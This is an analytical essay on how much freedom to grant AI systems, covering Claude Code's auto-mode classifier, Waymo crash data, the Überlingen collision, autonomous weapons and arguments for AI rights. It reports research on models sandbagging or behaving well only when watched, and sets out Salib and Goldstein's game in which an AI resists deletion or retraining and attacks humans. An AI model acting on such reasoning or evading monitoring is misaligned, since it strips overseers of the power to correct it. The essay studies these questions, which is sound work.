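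Anthropic says it trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code, it has also added a check outside the model. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier, a separate automated reviewer, that examines each action before it happens and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, citing tests in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

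Auto mode, which people already use, grants freedom by degrees, with fixed limits and a rule for taking freedom away. However, it does not appear to include promotion. Its classifier evaluates each action as it comes up, and Anthropic describes no way for an agent to earn more freedom through a clean record. Leaving out promotion may be wise, because it is the part of the theory that depends most on prediction.

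### How people grant freedom in practice

Before that change, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user chose otherwise, and Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use shows that people mostly granted it freedom for short periods. The median turn, measured from when Claude started work to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The runs of over 45 minutes that drew attention were among the longest 0.1% of turns. These longest turns had shortened somewhat by mid-February, possibly because the number of users had doubled since the start of the year.

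Experienced users gave Claude more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product about ten times. Anthropic thinks they had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, so it advises regulators against requiring approval of every action. The figures would also fit experienced users taking on harder work that needed more correction. People who liked the results were also presumably more likely to reach 750 sessions.

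When Anthropic's staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Advocates of gradual freedom would hope for this pattern, but the models were also improving during that time, and Claude graded the results.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as running a program or sending a message, from outside developers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude Code partly compensated for the lower human involvement by asking for clarification more than twice as often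 on its most complex tasks as on its simplest, though Anthropic concedes that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

These numbers come from one company's customers. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether somebody reviewed the work afterwards. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test code and undo changes that fail, so a low rate of irreversible actions there is weak evidence of a low rate in medicine or finance.

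People may also not match freedom to the stakes at all. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, found that the autonomy respondents reported granting varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Some of that variation may be sensible. A separate study by Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject, and an expert can probably spot a bad result sooner. But by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, which suggests that many users would rather not grant freedom by degrees.

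### Whether small tasks predict large ones

Promoting a system on its record assumes that the record predicts what it will do next. The simplest of several reasons to doubt this is statistical. Suppose an agent has completed *n* similar, independent orders without a serious mistake. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 300 clean orders, the shopkeeper can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To be as confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 clean orders. She might place 300 orders for milk within a few years, but she will buy freezers perhaps twice in her life, which is too few to build a useful record.

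Large tasks may also differ in kind from small ones, because they have more steps and early errors have more time to spread. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. They also cite research in which models recognised that they were being evaluated, or deliberately performed below their ability. A system that behaved well only when monitored could have the same record as a trustworthy one. The graded approach makes such behaviour harder to detect because it rewards a good record partly with less monitoring, so there may be less evidence about a system as its tasks become riskier.

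Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single reputation score with a portfolio of credentials, each issued by another party and tied to a particular skill. A credential for ordering groceries would then not qualify an agent to replace the freezers. They also propose assessing how an agent did the work, including whether it followed safety rules, since a reckless method can still produce a good result.

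I think the strongest reply from defenders of gradual freedom is that granting freedom in stages limits the damage when a prediction fails.

If the shopkeeper raises the checkpoint from $500 to $700, she risks at most another $200 on each unapproved order, however badly she has misjudged the agent. Employers likewise promote people on imperfect evidence. Granting the agent full freedom at the outset would require an even bolder prediction.

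This reply depends on the steps being small, and some decisions, such as launching a missile, can't be tried first at low stakes. A weapon's record in exercises and simulations may be the only evidence available before its first real attack. For systems like that, the opponents of full autonomy have the better argument.

### Where the ladder ends

If AI systems always gain more freedom when their record is good, they could end up making decisions on society's behalf. In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether this should happen. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said earlier that month that offering to cure cancer on the condition that "you are going to lose all agency and control" is "a terrible sales pitch". The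 Straits Times reported both remarks in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

The dispute peaked on 25 November, when Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. The report gave a second-hand account, citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees there had come to agree that humans will and should hand over authority safely, and should not fight to keep control. Anthropic disputed the portrayal and said it trains Claude to preserve human control.

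NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes a post in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but that even if they were right, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He said the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also complained that some rival chief executives repeat slogans about AI being just a tool but do nothing different in their products.

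His critics could point to his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders", giving orders to humans and to other AI systems, and in February 2026 he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over". The first was a prediction, which doesn't mean he wanted it to happen. The second is consistent with his post if he meant particular tasks, since he distinguishes AI running the world from AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

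Amodei's argument would hold even if AI made better decisions than people, so no record of reliability could refute it. Advocates of gradual freedom need a similar argument if they want to limit how much freedom a system can earn, because otherwise a system with a flawless record would keep gaining more. Their concern with reversibility gives some support for a limit. A society that handed its government over to AI might lose the skill or the power to take it back, and these advocates hold that irreversible steps require the most caution.

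Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the line between doing tasks and governing is hard to maintain. Software that orders a hospital's waiting list does a task, but it also determines who gets treated first. AI development raises the same difficulty. Amodei said that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own, and that limits might be needed, but did not say where to set them. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

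## The case for letting capable systems act

Until a system is given more freedom, people keep doing the work it could do and making their usual mistakes. If the system would have made fewer, the delay harms someone. Some people therefore argue that withholding freedom from a capable system is also a choice with victims. Those victims are hard to notice, because nobody can say which of last year's crashes a driverless car would have avoided.

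This argument from comparative harm has three premises:

- The system causes less harm than people do at the same task.
- A human step, such as an approval or an override, adds error or delay.
- The fair comparison is with how people really perform, mistakes included.

A city might accept that driverless cars are safer than human drivers and still want a person supervising each car. Anyone who wanted to remove the supervisor would have to show that supervision makes things worse or costs more than the extra safety is worth. The premise about harm therefore supports replacing the driver, but removing the supervisor also requires the premise about the human step.

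### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for the premise about harm comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Its cars were in crashes that injured someone 0.67 times per million miles, compared with 3.77 times for human-driven vehicles, a rate 82% lower. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, a difference of 95%.

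Waymo's injury rate is based on about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, far below the human figure. The sample of serious crashes is much smaller. Waymo had about three, where the human rate predicts 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

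The advantage is much larger for some types of crash than for others. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at human rates, and in 2 single-vehicle crashes, compared with 72. The improvement was proportionally smallest for rear-end crashes, of which there were 88, compared with 169 expected.

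In most of those 88, the Waymo car was probably in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from every American operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, whereas the ratio for human drivers was one to one. Driverless cars might get hit more often because they brake abruptly, which would make their ratio look better than it should, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

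Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. They read the written account of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 0.28 injury crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 1.49 per million miles for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32).

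Teoh and colleagues still had to take the mileage from Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough. They warn that the results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate. Another operator, Cruise, stopped running driverless cars in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The evidence therefore supports letting Waymo's cars drive themselves in the areas where they have been tested, but not driverless cars in general.

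### Which human drivers to compare with

On Waymo's figures, a million driverless miles involve 3.77 − 0.67 = 3.1 fewer vehicles in injury crashes than a million human miles. If each of those crashes would have hurt one person, that is about three injuries avoided. The answer changes a great deal with the benchmark:

| Human benchmark | Human rate | Waymo rate | Fewer per million miles | Reduction |
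|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities | 3.77 | 0.67 | 3.10 | 82% |
| The same, without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 1.89 | 74% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 6.04 | 90% |
| Waymo, Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 71% |
| Teoh and colleagues, all cities | 1.49 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 81% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 76% |

The two estimates for San Francisco differ by a factor of six, mainly because they use different rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and used police reports without adjustment. Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be more dangerous, and assumed that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. The years covered also differ. Waymo's weighting makes sense, since a taxi downtown replaces a human driver there, but it makes the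 number of injuries avoided depend heavily on the model. The percentage reduction varies much less, from 71% to 90% in the table, and the lowest figure for any of Waymo's cities is 65%, in Los Angeles.

All of these benchmarks include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that the benchmarks measure how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive, and consider both comparisons legitimate. The appropriate one depends on who is deciding. A city that licenses a taxi fleet should use the average, because the fleet would replace average drivers. A sober, attentive woman choosing between her own car and a Waymo should compare the Waymo with her own driving. On Waymo's figures, she would need an injury-crash rate 82% below average to do as well.

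Comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars also narrows the gap a little. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. By those figures, the newer human-driven cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than average, so better cars account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

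Critics of driverless cars often compare them with perfection rather than with human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people expect the machines to be flawless while accepting the human record. That is a fair objection to bans, but a weaker reply to someone who wants a particular fault fixed, since a car can be safer than human drivers overall and still handle school buses badly.

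Driverless taxis are often empty, which further complicates the comparison with human drivers. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises their figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. These figures compare how bad crashes are once they happen, so the adjustment does not cancel 42% of Waymo's lower crash rate. Waymo also points out that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also rarer, by 82%.

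Exposing fewer people to danger is a benefit, provided that empty taxis don't add too much traffic. At Waymo's rates, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. The safety gain is much larger when a robotaxi replaces a drunk driver, but a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk to the shops adds risk, however well the car drives.

Waymo also uses the comparison to argue against waiting. It cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which compared releasing cars slightly safer than people with waiting for much safer ones, and found in its models that early release prevented more harm. But releasing cars too soon could also delay the much safer ones, which should matter to anyone who supports early release to prevent harm. Teoh and colleagues describe how two notorious crashes, one involving a Cruise car and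 a fatal one involving an Uber test car, were enough to damage public confidence and shut programmes down.

### The collision over Überlingen

Driverless cars provide little evidence about the human step, because Waymo's crash figures have no comparison group with a safety driver on board. The standard example is TCAS, a collision-avoidance system on airliners that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At high altitude, it warns the pilots about 48 seconds before that moment and tells them to climb or descend at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

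On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephones, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

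The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the two aircraft collided. Both crews heard a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend. After another seven seconds, TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system said to climb, and the commander replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his instruction. The Boeing's pilots were following TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. They collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

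In the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), German investigators identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. The investigators also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. Each crew did what its training required, but the Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow TCAS.

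In 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets flying standards, advised only that a pilot with conflicting instructions "should" follow TCAS. Its amended procedures require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction and forbid them to manoeuvre the opposite way. Pilots may depart from it if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of nearby ground take priority. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) dates the amendment to November 2003.

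Überlingen supports the premise about the human step only under narrow conditions. The choice was between climbing and descending, it had to be made within half a minute, and the machine had better information. FlightGlobal explains that a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A purchasing agent with a week to choose a supplier is in a very different position. Even so, studies have found that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

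The accident is also evidence for having one clear order of priority, whether TCAS or the controller comes first. If both crews had ignored TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended below a Boeing that was still flying level, and they might well have missed each other. They collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller. TCAS deserved priority because it was faster and more accurate, but even a rule that put the controller first could have saved both aircraft.

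The same conflict had arisen seventeen months earlier in a near miss over Japan. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him and ignored a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft descended as TCAS had told it to. The pilots could see each other, and the 747 dived under the other plane at the last moment, seriously injuring nine people on board. So human judgement helped create the danger and then prevented the collision. TCAS also had faults. According to *Follow the TCAS RA*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, a later version of the software corrected problems with instructions that reverse direction partway through an encounter.

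In these cases TCAS never flew the aircraft. The 2003 rule required pilots to follow TCAS instructions, except when doing so would be dangerous. Justifying the pilot's removal would take further evidence, because a pilot can notice when that exception applies.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Steps that require a human can also slow work down, and the delay grows with the number of systems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed. About 10,000 AI agents found the answer in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Their computer-checked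 proof shows that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI authorised the agents to act together when it chose the problem and put them to work on it jointly. This differs from the case of pricing agents that drift into high prices nobody asked for. Requiring a person to approve every step would have been impractical. If each agent had asked one question an hour, and a person had needed a minute to answer, OpenAI would have needed about 167 people answering without a break for the whole 88 hours.

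A person could leave the agents alone because the result was easy to check. A wrong turn in a proof wastes computing time, and a computer can test the finished argument line by line, so one check at the end replaced thousands along the way. The example supports the premise about delay, but not the premise about harm. Human mathematicians working on fluid equations were not injuring anyone, and slower progress would have meant less knowledge, not more deaths. The example also doesn't show that 10,000 agents could safely run a hospital, where mistakes reach patients before anyone can check the result.

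The project still led to a dispute over credit. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool for the previous two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. The proof can be correct whoever is right about the credit, since a proof checker tests only whether each step follows. Settling the dispute would require records of the agents' inputs and of what the people directing them knew.

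On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of their own, made with heavy help from AI, that the speed can become infinite without any outside force. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, discussed it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge stayed closely involved and also got a major result within a few months, which suggests that the choice is not simply between a free team of agents and slow human research.

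### Armed robots and the laws of war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin applies the argument from comparative harm to autonomous weapons, which he thinks might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later papers, he starts from how soldiers behave. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical service, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property without need.

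Arkin thinks a robot could do better than a human soldier. It has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of a target, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. It would not take revenge for a dead friend. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report any crimes they committed. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that would compare each proposed attack with rules taken from the laws of war and block any that broke them.

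The main objection is that this compares real soldiers with imaginary robots. The survey is evidence that people behave badly, which supports using real human performance as the standard, but it provides no evidence about whether a robot would behave better. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, partly because the law defines a civilian mostly as someone who is not a combatant, which programmers cannot easily turn into a test. For example, a farmer with a rifle may be guarding his sheep, but a governor that misclassifies him as a fighter will approve the attack without breaking any of its rules.

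Arkin accepts that his claim is a hypothesis. He replies that a robot need only be better than soldiers in the same situation, and that research can establish whether it is. He expects robots to be used first for narrow tasks alongside troops, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers. He would support a moratorium until robots meet that standard, but he opposes a permanent ban because it could end research that might save civilians.

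This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't justify using the weapons now. It also doesn't explain how anyone would run the test. Waymo's case depends on millions of ordinary miles, public crash reports and a human benchmark from the same streets. Armies publish nothing comparable about how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians in a given kind of operation, and an enemy would try to fool the robots in ways that no exercise had included. A moratorium would also need agreement among the same states that failed in Geneva to agree to negotiate a treaty.

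Even a robot that passed might not reduce total harm. Taxis with a low crash rate can still cause more crashes if they add enough miles, and a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be quicker to fight. Arkin's comparison covers only how a robot behaves once a battle has started, so judging whether armed robots would spare civilians also requires an estimate of how many more battles there would be.

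## The case for treating some systems as responsible or as owed freedom

Arguments about driverless cars and armed robots mostly concern how a machine's freedom would affect people. Some philosophers and lawyers argue instead that a system could be responsible for what it does. Others argue that people could owe a system freedom for its own sake, as they owe it to one another.

Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A company can be responsible for a debt or a crime, but hardly anyone thinks that closing it down wrongs the company. Most people think they owe a dog decent treatment but don't hold it responsible for stealing food. Someone could likewise believe that an automated purchasing agent should be held responsible for its orders but is not owed freedom.

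### Moral agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders argued that a system is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside prompt, and change the rules by which it does so. It needs no thoughts, feelings or free will. A purchasing program that reacts to prices, starts orders unprompted and revises its ordering rules after late deliveries would probably qualify. If it bought up all the baby formula in town, it would, on their account, be the source of a moral wrong.

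Floridi and Sanders called such an agent "accountable", meaning only that the harm came from it, not that it was to blame. People could respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. This is a modest result, since engineers already do all three to faulty machines without calling them moral agents. It is mainly useful when many people each contributed a little to a system and none of them intended or foresaw what it did.

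Christian List goes further in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which compares AI systems with corporations. A corporation can reach a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose three directors agree to buy from a supplier only if it is both reliable and cheap. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only reliable, and the third thinks it is only cheap. If the board votes on each question separately, both pass by two votes to one and the company buys, although two of the three directors would have decided against it.

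List holds that an entity is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options morally and controls which one it takes. He thinks corporations can meet these conditions and AI systems might. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if someone has agreed to accept liability.

A weakness of the comparison is that a corporation's moral judgement may simply be that of the people inside it, who understand why fraud is wrong. Fines, too, work on a corporation because its owners dislike losing money. List could answer that only the judgements and actions matter, whatever produces them, but this wouldn't settle what a court could take from an AI system that would matter to it.

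### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that a community can give an AI system legal duties without first settling what the system really is. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community assigns to solve practical problems. The bundle includes responsibilities, which the entity owes to others, and rights, which others owe to it. A community can assign these separately. An AI system could sign contracts and face penalties without getting a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

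Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is no owner to sue. Courts have long had a similar problem with ships, whose owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and, if no owner comes forward to settle the claim, sell the ship or its cargo to pay. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a public register, so the court could find it.

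A community can also give an entity rights without first deciding that it has a mind. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it is conscious. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor and have duties of guardianship toward it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a community that comes to feel the same way about an AI system that has taught its children for generations.

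The comparison with ships is only partly reassuring. A ship is a single valuable object, so arresting it hurts its owner, who then has a reason to look after the next one. An agent may have copies in five countries and no money. A court could usefully stop one copy, but the victim might get no compensation.

If personhood is whatever a community finds it useful to confer, it is also hard to say that a community is wrong to deny personhood to a being that can suffer. The bundle therefore works better for assigning responsibility than for working out what people owe a machine.

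### A game between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that future AI systems of roughly human ability should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. These rights would give the systems something to lose, which is meant to protect people from systems whose goals conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein don't argue that the systems would deserve these rights, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

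At present a company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it. Either would stop a system with a goal of its own from achieving it, so the system has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "AIs" and "humans". To attack means to try to defeat the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

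| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

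An obvious remedy is to give the AI a right not to be deleted or retrained. Humans would still make it work for them, but would have to treat it better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI then gets 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. But this works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no right of this kind could keep the peace. Humans also lose something by honouring the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

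Trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and that each such deal is worth 3 to each side. The two sides can keep trading for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals each has 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack. The game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
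|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Contract rights matter because neither side will deliver first unless a court can hold the other to the agreement. The two sides could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since there might be no court left to enforce it.

Trade does not make war irrational, however. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the new game a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Their payoffs can be used to work out how much trust that takes. Let *p* be the probability, in the AI's estimate, that humans will trade, and let *V* be the total value of trading. Trading is the better choice when

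*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

If *V* is 5,001, the AI must be more than 99.9% sure that humans will cooperate. If *V* is 6,000, it must be more than 50% sure, and if *V* is 10,000, about 17% is enough. So the proposal is fragile if trade is only slightly better than a successful attack and quite robust if trade is far better. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become enormous. They would also grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

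The game also leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more deals. That holds only for a patient AI. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, the AI would prefer peace only if it valued a deal a year away at about 80% or more of one today. With one deal a week, the minimum would be about 97%. These thresholds are only illustrations because the payoffs are made up, but an AI that expected humans to repeal its rights within months would discount the future much more steeply than they allow.

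Humans must also have something to sell, and for this Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. For the same reason, an AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers. But the lawyer hires help because her hours are limited, whereas an AI can copy itself, so its limits would more likely be chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that if energy were the limit, an AI might gain more by taking the energy people live on than by trading with them.

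The most worrying objection is that owning property would let a hostile AI buy weapons, influence and more computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights can at worst delay the conflict, though they accept that a delayed conflict could be worse. They would also forbid AI systems with rights to improve themselves without human oversight, and fine those that did. Their claim that such an AI would attack anyway comes from the first table and is only as reliable as the payoffs in it. They also count any AI that needs only some extra money to become a threat as already hard to control, which makes it easy to conclude that rights rarely turn a safe system into a dangerous one.

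Their evidence from human affairs is encouraging but limited. They cite research that finds less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. But neither group could copy itself or expect to stop needing the other.

### Beings designed to want to serve

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would work even if nothing could go well or badly for an AI system. But people can owe a system freedom for the system's own sake only if it has moral status, meaning that it matters in itself.

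Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AI systems would deserve as much moral consideration as people. They reason that if one being deserves less consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why, and that there could be AI systems that do not differ from people in any relevant way. They add that people would probably owe such systems more than they owe human strangers, as parents owe more to their own children.

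The argument does not depend on any one theory of what gives a being moral status. In a later paper, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza do assume that consciousness, or at least the potential for it, is necessary for human-like status. They expect experts to keep disagreeing about which machines are conscious. Someone who had to choose between saving five people and six robots from a fire could then make a terrible mistake either way. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend not building systems whose status would be unclear.

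If people built a system with full moral status, they might be tempted to make it enjoy working for them. Petersen defends doing so in *Designing People to Serve*. He assumes that being a person depends on how something is organised, not on what it is made of, so a robot could be a person with the same moral standing as a human.

Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make any kind of person at the push of a button. One button combines a couple's DNA to produce an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. Another makes a robot with a similar mind, and the fact that it is metal does not seem to matter morally. The next makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics, as many parents would like their children to do. Later buttons make a person whose greatest pleasure is making others happy, and one who loves folding laundry. Petersen finds no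 button in the series that would be wrong to push.

Petersen supports this with a thought experiment. Natural selection might one day produce humans who love helping others above all else, and it would not be wrong to give birth to one. If the Person-o-Matic made an exact copy of such a human, Petersen argues, the copy would be free if the original was. On his view, autonomy requires being able to reflect on one's desires and reconsider them, as Gandhi did when he fasted. Nobody chooses the desires they start with, so an artificial person who can reflect on a love of laundry is as free as anyone else.

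Schwitzgebel and Garza think a being with human-like status needs more than the ability to reflect. In their view, it should also have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones its designers gave it. They worry most about servants that would cheerfully die for their makers' convenience. A servant could meet Petersen's standard by being able to question its desires, even if it had never had a chance to discover anything else worth wanting.

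Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, imagines the hardest case for critics of servitude, in which AI systems with moral status and roughly human intelligence are happy in their work, never do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. They have wanted to serve since they came into existence and want nothing else. Nobody needs to own or force them. Bales still thinks creating them would impair their autonomy, for two reasons.

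Bales thinks such a servant lacks autonomy partly because of what it wants. It vacuums because someone else wants a clean room and cooks because someone else wants dinner, and all its other aims depend on other people's wishes in the same way. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, although she also has other desires. Bales thinks that a being whose every aim depends on someone else's wishes lacks self-respect, and that autonomy requires self-respect.

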